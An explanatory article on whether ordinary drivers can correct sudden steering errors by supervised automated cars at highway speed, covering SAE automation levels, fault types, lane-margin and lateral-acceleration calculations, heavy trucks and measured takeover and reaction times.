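# Can a human driver recover from a sudden steering error by an automated car at highway speed?

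## What a sudden steering error is and who is expected to correct it

Many cars now on sale can steer themselves at 70 mph (113 km/h), but the driver must watch the road and correct the system's errors. At that speed, a car travels about 31 m for each second the driver takes to respond to a sudden steering error, and it also moves sideways. Whether an ordinary driver can bring it back depends on how sharply the system steers, how much room there is beside the car, and how quickly and skilfully the driver responds. It also depends on the type of system, because designers expect very different things of the driver from one type to another.

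### Who watches the road

Engineers and regulators usually describe automated driving in six levels. SAE International, a professional association of vehicle engineers, publishes the standard reference for these levels, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings, or intervenes for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
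| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises the system |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Watches the road throughout and steps in without waiting for an alert |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | May stop watching the road, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions, and brings the car to a safe stop if it cannot continue | Has no duty to take over |
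| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Has no duty to take over |

An automation level describes the role the designers give the person, whatever the person actually does. Someone who stops watching the road in a Level 2 car still has the role of driver.

Level 2 is supervised automation. SAE International defines supervising as monitoring the system's performance, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing any driving it leaves undone. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tells drivers in its public guide, "You drive, you monitor." The safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the automation is not required to warn the supervisor about a problem, and the supervisor has to spot it.

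A Level 3 system must issue a takeover request, which is an alert to resume driving, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. SAE International uses two sensor failures to show how this differs from Level 1. When a Level 3 car loses one of its radars, it issues the request, slows down and continues to drive while the person gets ready. When a Level 1 car that steers by camera loses the camera, the steering assistance switches off at the same moment as the message appears, so the driver has to steer at once. A Level 2 driver can face the same abrupt handover.

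A Level 3 user does not have to keep watch as a Level 2 driver does. SAE International compares the Level 3 user to a person who notices a telephone ringing without having watched it. Even so, the Level 3 user has to respond, without being asked, to a failure that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side.

A company developing a driverless car often tests it on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person who supervises the vehicle and corrects it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US crash investigator, separates these developmental systems from driver assistance on sale to the public in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. The two can look identical from the roadside. Both have a person who watches the automation and is supposed to intervene, and Koopman argues that the difference lies mainly in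 what the manufacturer intends the technology to become. In a sudden swerve, the safety driver has the same few metres of road as any other driver in which to correct the car, but is trained for the job.

The law in many countries follows the SAE scheme. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle-approval rules that the European Union and other members of the underlying agreement apply. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, leaves the driver responsible for the car at all times. It also requires manufacturers to keep the system's actions, including its failures, within what a driver can handle. These requirements come from the original text, and the United Nations (2025) has since circulated amendments.

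### Four kinds of steering error

A Level 2 system usually steers with a lane-centering function, which continuously adjusts the steering to hold the car on a path within its lane. Lane keeping assistance, an older and simpler feature, acts only when the car nears a line. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for NHTSA, examines how each function of a lane-centering system could fail. One function is to calculate the torque, or turning force, that will return the car to its path. The calculation can produce no torque, too little, too much, torque in the wrong direction, torque when the car is already on its path, intermittent torque, or a value that stays fixed while the car moves. The driver experiences all of these failures as a car that steers too little or too much. These errors can be divided into four kinds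 by how suddenly they happen and where on the road.

The mildest steering error is a slow drift, in which the car slides towards one side of its lane. The camera may have followed a worn line or an old road marking, or the system may be applying slightly less torque than the road requires. Drifts are usually silent failures, meaning faults that the system neither detects nor announces. If the software misjudges where the lane is, it calculates that the car is centred and gives no warning. A drift can also speed up, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that cars using Level 2 systems can leave the lane abruptly.

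A car that loses steering in a bend runs wide. On a straight road the same loss might go unnoticed for some time, so Becker and colleagues say that how quickly the car goes off course depends heavily on the shape of the road. Sometimes the driver gets a message as the system switches off, but there may be no message if the system is still working and has reached the most torque it can apply. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, give a torque limit in a curve as an example of something drivers must detect themselves. They use "silent failure" only for a system that is not working as intended, not for one that has reached a limit stated in the manual. This distinction is useful to engineers and lawyers, but a driver who gets no alert has the same problem to solve in both cases.

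UNECE tries to reduce the effects of this kind of error. If a system reaches its limits while the driver is not steering and a front tyre starts to cross the lane line, the system must keep helping as far as it can and warn the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration. But by then, the car has already used up the spare room in its lane.

The driver may feel sudden unwanted torque before seeing anything. The steering wheel jerks to one side, as if a passenger had grabbed it. An electronic fault might reverse the direction of the steering command, or a sensor might register the driver's push on the wheel as a push the opposite way. Self-checks in the steering electronics can catch some of these faults, cut the motor and warn the driver, but a warning light that comes on with the jerk gives no time to prepare.

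In a commanded swerve, the software chooses a wrong path and the steering follows it accurately, so the steering hardware can be working perfectly. This happened in 2022, when a TuSimple test truck veered across an Arizona highway. To a following driver, the car would appear to be making an emergency lane change with nothing to avoid. The car usually gives no warning, because the wheel angle matches the steering command and a check comparing the two detects no fault. Koopman classes sudden swerving as a "misbehavior", meaning a design defect, as opposed to a limitation that a driver can understand and learn to expect.

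The usual engineering analysis of faults also does not fully cover commanded swerves. Becker and colleagues followed ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, which covers malfunctioning electronics. They therefore left out cases in which working sensors misread the road or another function, such as automatic lane changing, sends the lane-centering system a wrong request. Both can cause a swerve, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they need a separate analysis.

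### From a command to the road wheels

A steering command starts with the sensors, mainly cameras, which locate the lane lines. The lane-centering software picks a reference path, often the middle of the lane but sometimes closer to the inside of a bend. It compares that path with the car's position and heading, calculates the correction, and converts it into a torque request. The steering system combines this request with the driver's effort and any requests from other systems, such as stability control, and turns the front wheels. An error can enter at any of these steps, and the earlier it enters, the more normal the later steps will look.

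In most cars, electric power steering carries out the last step. Becker, Brewer and colleagues describe its layout in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*. An electric motor, mounted on the steering column or on the rack between the front wheels, adds its torque to the driver's, and a permanent mechanical link joins the steering wheel to the road wheels. The automation uses this same motor to steer the car. Because of the link, a driver holding the wheel can feel the automation steer and push against it. If the motor loses power, the driver can still steer, but with more effort.

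Steer-by-wire removes the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels in normal use. Sensors measure how far and how hard the driver turns the steering wheel, and a motor turns the road wheels to match. A second motor produces the resistance that the driver feels. Some designs keep a steering column as a mechanical backup, and others have none. Steer-by-wire can fail in ways that conventional steering does not. The road wheels may respond late, in jerks, or not at all, and false resistance at the steering wheel may lead a driver to steer the wrong way.

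Drivers can override the automation in several ways:

- Turning the steering wheel is the most direct. UNECE requires that it take priority over the automated steering and that it need a force of no more than 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag hanging from the rim. Manufacturers may also cap the automation's steering authority, the greatest angle, torque or rate of change that it can command, so that a person can overpower it.
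- Pressing the brake slows the car, but it may leave the steering fault in place. UNECE requires braking to override only the automated control of speed. In some cars it suspends lane centering too.
- Using the turn signal suspends lane centering in some cars.
- A button or stalk switches the system off, once the driver has found it.

Manufacturers have not standardized how lane centering responds to the brake or the turn signal, according to a 2018 assessment by Becker and colleagues, so a driver's habit from one car may not work in another. Under the UN rules, a system may also stay active while the driver overrides it, so turning the wheel firmly does not necessarily switch it off.

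### Measuring room and time

The lane margin is the room between the side of a centred car and the lane line. A US highway lane is typically about 3.6 m wide and a car about 1.8 m, which leaves 0.9 m on each side. A heavy truck, about 2.6 m wide, has only 0.5 m.

Time to lane crossing is the time until the vehicle crosses the edge of its lane if nobody acts. A centred car that slides sideways at a steady 0.3 m/s uses up its 0.9 m of room in 3 seconds. That figure is measured from the side of the vehicle, but some researchers measure from its centre. The centre of that car starts 1.8 m from the line, so the same slide would then count as 6 seconds.

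Reaction time runs from the start of the fault, or of the warning where there is one, to the driver's first action. Koopman instead uses perception-response time, which starts only when a person could perceive the problem. The two are almost the same for a jerk at the wheel but can differ a good deal for a slow drift, because the car may move for a while before anyone could tell that something was wrong. Takeover time runs from a takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, so a silent failure, which comes with no request, has no takeover time. Times measured with a warning may understate how long a driver takes to respond without one.

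Safety engineers summarize all of this as controllability, the likelihood that ordinary drivers can avoid harm once a given fault has occurred. ISO 26262 grades it from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Engineers combine this grade with the severity of the possible injuries and how often the driving situation arises to determine how rigorously they must guard against the fault, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. For a fault that could kill someone in an everyday situation such as highway driving, C1 leads to a B, C2 to a C and C3 to a D, so a more optimistic view of drivers' ability to avoid harm lowers the safety requirements for the car.

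That view is hard to define precisely for supervised cars. Becker and colleagues assessed Level 2 twice, once for a driver engaged in the driving and once for a driver who is not. UNECE tells manufacturers to allow for the driver's reaction time, but its controllability clause specifies only a reaction time "as relevant to the situation", with no figure.

To recover, the driver has to notice the error, act on it and steady the car, all of which take time. Pipkorn and colleagues divide the first two stages further, using video to mark when a driver first looks surprised, when a hand first touches the wheel, and when steering or braking begins. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel doesn't have to reach for it, but still has to recognise the fault and choose a response. After the first steering input, the car is still pointing the wrong way and moving sideways, so the driver has to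 stop that motion, steer back, and straighten up before the car reaches the opposite line.

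## How far the car moves sideways before the driver acts

A steering error makes the car accelerate sideways toward the edge of its lane. At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), a one-degree error at the front wheels can put an ordinary car over the line in about a second. The driver has to start correcting before then to stay in the lane.

### From wheel angle to lateral acceleration

A car whose front wheels point slightly to one side follows a circle. At low speed the radius of that circle is L/δ, where L is the wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) and δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians. Any car going round a circle of radius R at speed v accelerates towards its centre at v²/R. Putting the two together gives the lateral acceleration, a:

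a = v²δ / L

Sideways acceleration increases with the square of speed, so the same steering angle has a much larger effect on a highway than in town. For a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase, turning the front wheels one degree produces 0.5 m/s² at 20 mph, 1.1 m/s² at 30 mph and 6.1 m/s² at 70 mph.

Real cars turn less sharply than this. Their tyres have to slip sideways a little to produce any force, and the suspension and steering flex under load. In most cars these effects are larger at the front than at the rear, so the car needs extra wheel angle to hold a given bend as its speed rises. Engineers call this understeer, and they measure it by the understeer gradient, K, which is the extra wheel angle needed for each unit of lateral acceleration. With understeer, the formula becomes:

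a = v²δ / (L + Kv²)

Vilela and Barbosa (2011), in *Analytical Models Correlation for Vehicle Dynamic Handling Properties*, measured K on two cars by driving them round a circle at slowly rising speed. They found 3.85 and 4.03 degrees per g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If both cars have a 2.8 m wheelbase, one degree of steering at the front wheels produces only 1.7 to 1.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration at 70 mph, less than a third of what it would produce without understeer. Between 100 and 120 km/h, the first car's sideways acceleration per degree rises only from about 1.7 to 1.9 m/s².

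The size of the correction depends on how much of the car the model includes. Using a model with only the car's mass and tyres, Vilela and Barbosa found an understeer gradient of 0.53 degrees per g for the first car, which would imply 4.6 m/s² per degree at 70 mph. Most of the gap closed when they added the flex in the suspension and steering and the slight turning of the wheels as the body rolls. Their test was slow, so it gives the acceleration a car settles at, not its behaviour in the first few tenths of a second after a jerk.

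One degree at the front wheels is a small movement for a driver to see or feel. In these two cars it corresponds to about 16 degrees at the steering wheel, less than a twentieth of a turn.

### From acceleration to the lane line

A car that starts with no sideways speed and accelerates steadily at a moves a distance y in time t:

y = ½at²

With a lane margin of 0.9 m, the car reaches the line in 1.3 s at a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², 0.77 s at 3 m/s² and 0.55 s at 6 m/s². Increasing the acceleration sixfold therefore cuts the time by about 60%. The distance grows with the square of time, so the car moves little at first. At 3 m/s², it covers only about 0.2 m in the first half of the 0.77 s and the other 0.7 m in the second half.

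Some cars have less than 0.9 m on each side. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) uses the same geometry to set a steering tolerance for neural networks that drive a simulated Tesla Model 3. The car is 2.16 m wide including its mirrors and the lane is 3.5 m wide, which leaves 0.67 m on each side. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the mirror would reach the line in 0.67 s.

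Ghalan and colleagues also calculated the largest constant steering error the car could have for 1.85 s without exceeding its margin. They fitted that duration to a simulated car's departures from its lane, with no person at the wheel. At their test speed of 20 mph, without understeer, the limit is 0.84 degrees. The same formula gives 0.07 degrees at 70 mph, or about 0.2 degrees with the understeer of Vilela and Barbosa's first car.

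A swerving car also points towards the line, so its front corner gets there before the middle of its side. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which sets out safety rules for an automated car, calculates the distance across the lane from the car's centre to its outermost corner as half of (length × sin θ + width × cos θ), where θ is the angle between the car and the lane. If a car 4.7 m long and 1.8 m wide accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² and points the way it is travelling, accounting for this angle means it first touches the line after 0.70 s instead of 0.77 s.

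Lateral acceleration takes time to build up, which gives the driver longer to react. *Intelligent transport systems*, from iTeh Standards, lists 5 m/s³ for lateral jerk and 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration as example limits for lane keeping assistance. If the jerk holds at 5 m/s³ until the acceleration reaches 3 m/s², the build-up lasts 0.6 s. In that time the car moves jt³/6, where j is the jerk, or 0.18 m, and gains a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. It crosses the remaining 0.72 m in another 0.45 s, so it reaches the line after about 1.05 s. That is nearly 0.3 s later than if the fault had started at full strength.

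comma.ai, in *Safety*, publishes a similar figure for openpilot, its driver-assistance software. It calculates that a car steering as hard as the international standards allow would take 0.9 s to move 1 m sideways. The formulas above give 0.82 s for that distance at a constant 3 m/s² and 1.10 s with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, so comma.ai's figure seems to allow for only part of the gradual build-up.

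### The latest useful response

A driver who acts only when the car touches the line is too late to keep it in the lane. A car accelerating sideways at 3 m/s² has reached a sideways speed of 2.3 m/s by then, and it keeps moving sideways until the correction removes that speed.

Suppose the driver responds at time t, and the correction accelerates the car back towards its lane at b. By time t the car has moved ½at² and has a sideways speed of at. Stopping it takes a further distance of (at)²/2b. The greatest displacement is the sum of the two:

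peak displacement = ½at²(1 + a/b)

Setting this equal to the margin, m, gives the latest response that keeps the car in its lane:

t = √(2m / (a(1 + a/b)))

If the correction is as strong as the fault (b = a), this reduces to √(m/a). The table gives the time the driver has in that case, with and without an empty shoulder 3 m wide beyond the line.

| Fault acceleration | Car reaches the line | Latest response to stay in lane | Latest response with a 3 m shoulder |
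|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.90 s | 1.34 s | 2.79 s |
| 1 m/s² | 1.34 s | 0.95 s | 1.97 s |
| 1.8 m/s² (about 1° with understeer) | 1.00 s | 0.71 s | 1.47 s |
| 3 m/s² | 0.77 s | 0.55 s | 1.14 s |
| 6 m/s² (about 1° without understeer) | 0.55 s | 0.39 s | 0.81 s |

The danger therefore depends heavily on what is beyond the line. Crossing on to an empty shoulder may do no harm. If the driver responds exactly at the line with b = a, the car stops moving sideways 1.8 m from where it began, however strong the fault is. That is just far enough to touch the side of a car centred in the neighbouring lane.

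Correcting sooner helps more than correcting harder. Against a fault of 3 m/s², a driver who corrects at 3 m/s² must respond within 0.55 s to keep the car from crossing the line. Doubling the correction to 6 m/s² extends that limit only to 0.63 s. Even an infinitely strong correction would have to start by 0.77 s, when the car reaches the line. With a weak correction of 1.5 m/s², the driver must respond within 0.45 s.

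The correction b is also the net acceleration, after the driver has overcome any steering the automation is still applying. In either of Vilela and Barbosa's cars, the driver would have to turn the steering wheel about 55 degrees, possibly against the steering motor, to go from 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration in one direction to 3 m/s² in the other.

The formula also gives the largest fault against which a driver with a given reaction time can keep the car in its lane, which is m/t² when b = a. A driver who responds after 1 s can manage a fault of up to 0.9 m/s², or about half a degree at the front wheels of the first car. For a driver who responds after 2 s, the limit is only 0.23 m/s², or about an eighth of a degree. In laboratory studies reviewed in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), drivers took roughly 1 to 2 s to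 respond to an obvious silent failure.

Mole and colleagues' simulator runs show that a car can leave its lane even if the driver takes over before it reaches the edge. Their drivers supervised a car travelling at only 8 m/s round a tight bend. Nine times, the driver took over with between 0.25 and 0.9 s left before the car crossed the edge, and it still left the road. Every driver who took over with less than 0.46 s left went off the road. In the sharpest failure they repeated, the car would have crossed the edge after 2.23 s. The formula with b = a puts the last useful response about 0.65 s before that. This is consistent with their results, although their drivers could correct harder or more gently than the formula assumes.

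A slow drift leaves much more time because the car's sideways speed stays constant while the driver reacts. *VLM-CASE* calculates the total sideways movement as the sideways speed times the response time, plus the distance needed to stop the drift. That distance is the sideways speed squared divided by 2b, where b is the sideways deceleration from the driver's correction. A car drifting at 0.3 m/s moves less than 5 cm further sideways once the driver corrects at a gentle 1 m/s². If the car would reach the line in 3 s, the driver can wait about 2.85 s before correcting.

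All these figures assume that the correction arrives instantly and in full, that the road is straight and that the speed stays constant. The first assumption overstates the driver's available time the most. If the steering takes 0.3 s to swing from a full fault of 3 m/s² to an equal correction in the opposite direction, the driver has to start within 0.40 s after the fault begins, instead of 0.55 s. A fault that builds gradually gives the driver more time. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³ and an instant correction, the driver can respond to a 3 m/s² fault as late as about 0.83 s after it begins.

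Constant speed is a safer assumption, because braking changes little in so short a time. Half a second of firm braking at 6 m/s² slows the car by 3 m/s, about a tenth of its speed. That would reduce the lateral acceleration from a given wheel angle by only 6% in Vilela and Barbosa's first car. Braking reduces the force of any crash that follows but does very little to keep the car in its lane.

### When the steering stops in a bend

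If the front wheels straighten in a bend, the car goes straight while the lane curves away from it. Relative to the lane, the car accelerates outwards at v²/R, so the same formulas apply.

Mole and colleagues analysed two bends that meet UK design standards. On one, a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 m taken at 70 mph, the car's sideways acceleration is about 0.49 m/s². They calculated that a car in the centre of a 3.65 m lane would reach the edge after 2.7 s. They treated the car as a single point, but the side of a car 1.8 m wide has only 0.93 m to travel and reaches the line after about 1.9 s. To keep the car in its lane, the driver has to respond within 1.4 s if the correction produces a net 0.49 m/s² back towards the lane, or within 1.8 s if it produces a net 3 m/s².

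The second example is a rural bend with a radius of 500 m, taken at 60 mph (97 km/h). The lateral acceleration is 1.4 m/s², nearly three times that in the first example. The car's side crosses the edge after about 1.1 s and its centre after 1.6 s. A driver who can correct at 3 m/s² has about 0.9 s to begin correcting.

Losing the steering on a gentle motorway bend is therefore much less severe than a one-degree swerve on a straight road. The rural example is about as severe as the swerve, even though the automation has only stopped steering. In practice the wheels may take a moment to straighten, which would give the driver slightly more time than these figures indicate.

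### Grip, steering motors and stability control

Tyre grip limits both the fault and the correction. A tyre shares its grip between steering and braking, and *VLM-CASE* gives the lateral acceleration left for steering as √((μg)² − aₓ²), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and aₓ is the braking deceleration. On a dry road with μ = 0.8, the car has 7.8 m/s² available in total. Braking at 6 m/s² leaves 5.1 m/s² for steering, which is more than enough to counter a 3 m/s² fault. On a slippery road with μ = 0.3, the total is only 2.9 m/s², and a driver who brakes at 2.5 m/s² has 1.5 m/s² left for steering.

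The tyres build up most of their sideways force after rolling less than half a metre, which takes about 0.015 s at 70 mph. The car's body takes longer to start turning, and the speed of the steering motor also affects how abruptly the fault begins.

To produce a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² in Vilela and Barbosa's first car, the motor has to turn the front wheels 1.7 degrees, or about 28 degrees at the steering wheel. If the acceleration builds at 5 m/s³, the steering wheel turns at about 47 degrees per second. A motor that can turn it at 200 degrees per second would get there in 0.14 s, leaving the driver with almost the same problem as an instant fault. Electric power steering has to keep up with a driver making an emergency swerve, so the motor can generally turn much faster than lane centering needs. The gradual onset in the earlier calculation therefore depends on software or electronics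 that limit the motor's speed.

The motors in steer-by-wire cars can even countersteer automatically in a skid. *Study on Driver-Dependent Stabilization Capabilities for Safe Chassis Control* (2025) treats this ability as a source of new failure risks and argues that such cars need sophisticated monitoring to remain controllable.

Electronic stability control would not correct a 3 m/s² swerve on a dry road if the automation turned the steering wheel and the car followed. The system brakes individual wheels when the car starts to spin or when its front tyres lose grip and it ploughs straight on. In its rule on stability control, NHTSA estimated that fitting the system would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for passenger cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles. But the system uses the angle of the steering wheel to estimate where the driver wants to go, and in this swerve the car's path matches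 that angle. The swerve also uses well under half of the available grip, so there is no skid to correct. Stability control becomes useful later, if the driver pulls the wheel back so hard that the car begins to slide.

NHTSA's study of lane centering by Becker and colleagues describes systems that help steer the car by braking the wheels on one side. In these systems, a wrong request from the lane-centering software could reach the brakes as well as the steering motor.

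### Why a heavy truck is worse placed

The time available is proportional to the square root of the lane margin, so a truck driver with a 0.5 m margin has about a quarter less time than a car driver at the same lateral acceleration. At 1 m/s², the truck reaches the line after 1.0 s, and the driver has to respond within 0.71 s if b = a. At 3 m/s², those times fall to 0.58 s and 0.41 s.

The same error in wheel angle makes a truck swerve less sharply than a car because the truck has a longer wheelbase. Without understeer, one degree at the front wheels of a tractor with a 6 m wheelbase produces about 2.9 m/s² of lateral acceleration at 70 mph, less than half the figure for the car. But if a truck does swerve as sharply as a car, its driver has less room and fewer safe ways to correct it.

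Rollover is the first constraint. A rigid vehicle would tip over at a lateral acceleration, in g, equal to its static stability factor, which is half the distance between the left and right wheels divided by the height of the centre of gravity. In a technical report for NHTSA, Jia-Ern Pai put the average factor for model year 2013 at 1.21 for sport utility vehicles and 1.18 for pickup trucks. Tyres on an ordinary dry road lose their grip at a lower lateral acceleration, so on a flat surface these vehicles usually slide before they tip.

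On a dry road, a loaded trailer may tip over before its tyres slide. If its wheels are 1.9 m apart and its centre of gravity is 2 m above the road, it would tip at a sideways acceleration of about 0.48 g, or 4.7 m/s². The real limit is lower because the trailer leans on its springs and tyres. The driver therefore cannot safely correct a sharp swerve at the 6 m/s² that a car might manage.

The trailer also responds later than the tractor. In a quick swerve and correction, it can still be swinging one way when the tractor has started to turn the other, and its rear end can swing wider than the tractor did. The trailer may then cross the line even though the driver has kept the cab inside the lane. A gentler correction reduces the swing but uses more road. Against a 3 m/s² fault, a truck driver who corrects at only 1.5 m/s² has to begin within 0.33 s.

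## How quickly drivers notice a fault and begin to steer

The time drivers take to respond to a steering error varies widely. In simulators, the delay before they act ranges from about a quarter of a second, when a gust pushes the vehicle sideways, to an average of nearly 20 seconds, when the car gives a minute's notice that it will stop driving. The range is wide partly because researchers start and stop timing at different moments, and partly because drivers tend to take longer to act when they have more time.

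Most data on drivers' response times come from takeovers after a warning. Road-test logs and simulated gusts give shorter times. Only a few experiments have timed drivers' responses to steering failures that came without a warning, which are the closest match to a sudden fault in a Level 2 car.

### Takeovers after a warning

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean of its 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions, was 2.72 s, and they ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. The longest came from an experiment in which the request to take over began a 60-second countdown, so drivers had little reason to hurry.

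Urgency had one of the largest effects on response time. In experiments that compared short and long deadlines, drivers took 1.35 s more on average when the deadline was long. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to respond from the motivation to do so, since someone who could steer within a second may first check the mirrors or sit up straight. In the situations they class as highly urgent, drivers took 2.25 s on average. But most of these situations still gave drivers up to 8 s before a collision, whereas a car that swerves at 3 m/s² crosses the lane line in less than 1 s.

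In only 34 of the 520 sets of conditions, drivers received no request to take over and had to respond to the event itself. They took 2.40 s on average, against 2.75 s with a request. These averages are not directly comparable, because the experiments without a request tended to use Level 2 systems, whose drivers are already supposed to be watching the road. Where researchers compared the two directly, a request shortened the response by 0.58 s on average. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with a much larger reduction of 64.7%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

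Zhang and colleagues also fitted an equation that estimates average takeover time from the conditions. It gives about 1.8 s for a Level 2 driver in an urgent situation with no audible or vibrating warning, no visual distraction, nothing in the hands and no traffic to consider. These conditions are the closest in their data to a silent steering fault, but the estimate describes drivers with their hands off the wheel, because Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments that required a hand on it.

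Several other conditions changed the average:

- Drivers responded about 1 s faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment than the first.
- Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 s.
- Drivers who could anticipate the request were about 0.5 s faster.
- A warning that drivers could hear or feel was 1.41 s faster than one they could only see.

Drivers can easily miss a visual warning. In the simulator experiment described in *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, every driver received a sound and a message on the central console, but half said afterwards that they had not seen the message.

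In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) analysed 466 warned takeovers by 57 drivers on a simulated motorway with a 100 km/h limit. They found that greater awareness of the situation was associated with faster responses, particularly reflexive ones. A Level 2 driver who is really supervising should therefore do better than the averages for people who were reading or playing a game.

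An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that fits every situation. The times usually have a long right tail, meaning most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer. In one experiment cited in the review, young drivers with no other task and little traffic around them took 2.58 s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.97 s. If a system allowed exactly the average time, many drivers would not have enough time to take over.

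Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82). They warn that crashes may come from extreme cases that their averages cannot describe, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Some experiments also left out drivers who never responded, which makes the published averages too short.

Measured reaction times also depend on what counts as a response. Many researchers stop timing when the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10% of its travel. A driver who resists a sudden jerk and holds the wheel still would not be counted as having responded, even though that may be the right thing to do.

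### Times recorded in road tests

Test drivers on public roads appear to react much faster. California requires companies testing automated cars there to report disengagements, which occur when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. The early reports had to include how long the driver took to do so, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019).

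Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first of these reports. After system failures, Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 s to react (165 cases) and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 s (487 cases). Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi later examined 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, using California data from 2014 to 2017. The manufacturers' average reaction times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 s from these data.

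Under the California rule, these figures measure the time from when the car alerts the driver to a failure until the driver takes manual control. As Dixit and colleagues point out, this leaves out the time needed to notice the problem. It also leaves out what the driver does afterward, so a short recorded time does not mean that the car stayed in its lane.

The drivers and roads were also unusual. Google's test drivers had formal training and instructions to take control whenever they felt it necessary. Of the 652 system failures that Dixit and colleagues analysed, only 13 happened on highways, where the average reaction time was 1.00 s. They also found that reaction times rose as the test cars covered more miles, which they interpret as a sign of growing trust. They could not use entries in which some companies reported only that their drivers had reacted in less than a second.

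The logs show that trained supervisors can catch errors without a warning. Google reported that its drivers took over on their own initiative for safety reasons 69 times, and its simulations indicated that 13 of those incidents would otherwise have ended in a collision. Because the rule measures reaction time from an alert, it provides no reaction times for these takeovers, the kind that most resembles a response to a silent failure.

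### Gusts and other jolts

Drivers can respond much faster to a physical jolt. Cioffi, Prakash and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Heavy-Vehicle Response to Crosswind*, using a simulator whose cab moves and turns. In the simulator, 28 volunteers drove a high-sided lorry at 65 and 80 km/h along a straight road with five tunnels. A crosswind of 15 to 30 m/s hit the lorry as it left each tunnel.

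For about the first 0.25 s after the gust, the drivers did almost nothing while the wind turned the lorry and the steering wheel moved in their hands. They then pushed back, and their effort on the wheel peaked 0.44 to 0.50 s after the gust in an empty lorry and 0.65 to 0.74 s in a loaded one. The wheel reached its greatest angle in the correcting direction after 0.75 to 0.90 s, and the lorry settled after about 2.5 s.

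A driver who responded this quickly to a 3 m/s² swerve would begin to steer before the 0.55 s limit for staying in the lane, but the correction would reach full strength only after it. A fast first reaction therefore does not guarantee a safe result. In the simulator, the lorry could leave its lane when the wind's sideways force was as little as a tenth of the lorry's weight. The drivers all began to react at about the same time but steered very differently, and a 0.2 s difference in the timing of the main correction could greatly change the lorry's path.

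Cioffi and colleagues' volunteers had several advantages over someone supervising automation. They were already steering, and they soon learned that a gust might follow each tunnel. All were male students, with an average age of 23. Most had little or no experience driving a truck, but an earlier simulator study with professional truck drivers found a similar initial delay.

Drivers respond more slowly to a hazard they see than to a jolt they feel. TRL, a British transport research organisation, quotes a summary of earlier studies of manual driving in which the shortest response to a reasonably clear and simple hazard was about 0.75 s, and 85 to 95% of drivers had responded by about 1.5 s.

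### How drivers sense that the steering is wrong

Drivers can detect a steering error in three ways. They feel the steering wheel turn or pull if their hands are on it, they feel the car accelerate sideways and begin to rotate, and they see the road ahead swing across the windscreen. *Drivers' Perceived Sensitivity to Crosswinds and to Low-Frequency Aerodynamic Lift Fluctuations* (2023) reports a simulator study in which 38 drivers rated how strongly gusts disturbed the car. Their ratings matched the car's sideways acceleration, its rate of rotation and the curve of its path. These ratings show what drivers notice, but they don't measure how soon drivers notice it.

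These cues are stronger when the car swerves harder. A car following a curved path rotates at a rate equal to its lateral acceleration divided by its speed, so at 70 mph a 3 m/s² swerve turns the car at about 5.5 degrees per second. If the fault starts at full strength, after a quarter of a second the car has moved only 9 cm sideways but points 1.4 degrees away from the lane. The driver is therefore likely to notice the change in the view ahead before the change in the car's position. A 0.5 m/s² fault turns the car at only 0.9 degrees per second, which is much easier to miss.

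In experiments at town speeds, drivers also responded more reliably to strong cues than to weak ones. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, tested 24 drivers in one simulator and 27 in another. The drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often did not react at all when the automation failed while their own car was moving slowly. These failures had little immediate effect on the car's position, though it might drift slowly from the middle of the lane.

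One explanation for slow responses to weak cues is evidence accumulation, in which the brain adds up signs of error over time and triggers a response when the total reaches a threshold. A small error would therefore have to last longer than a large one before the driver responds.

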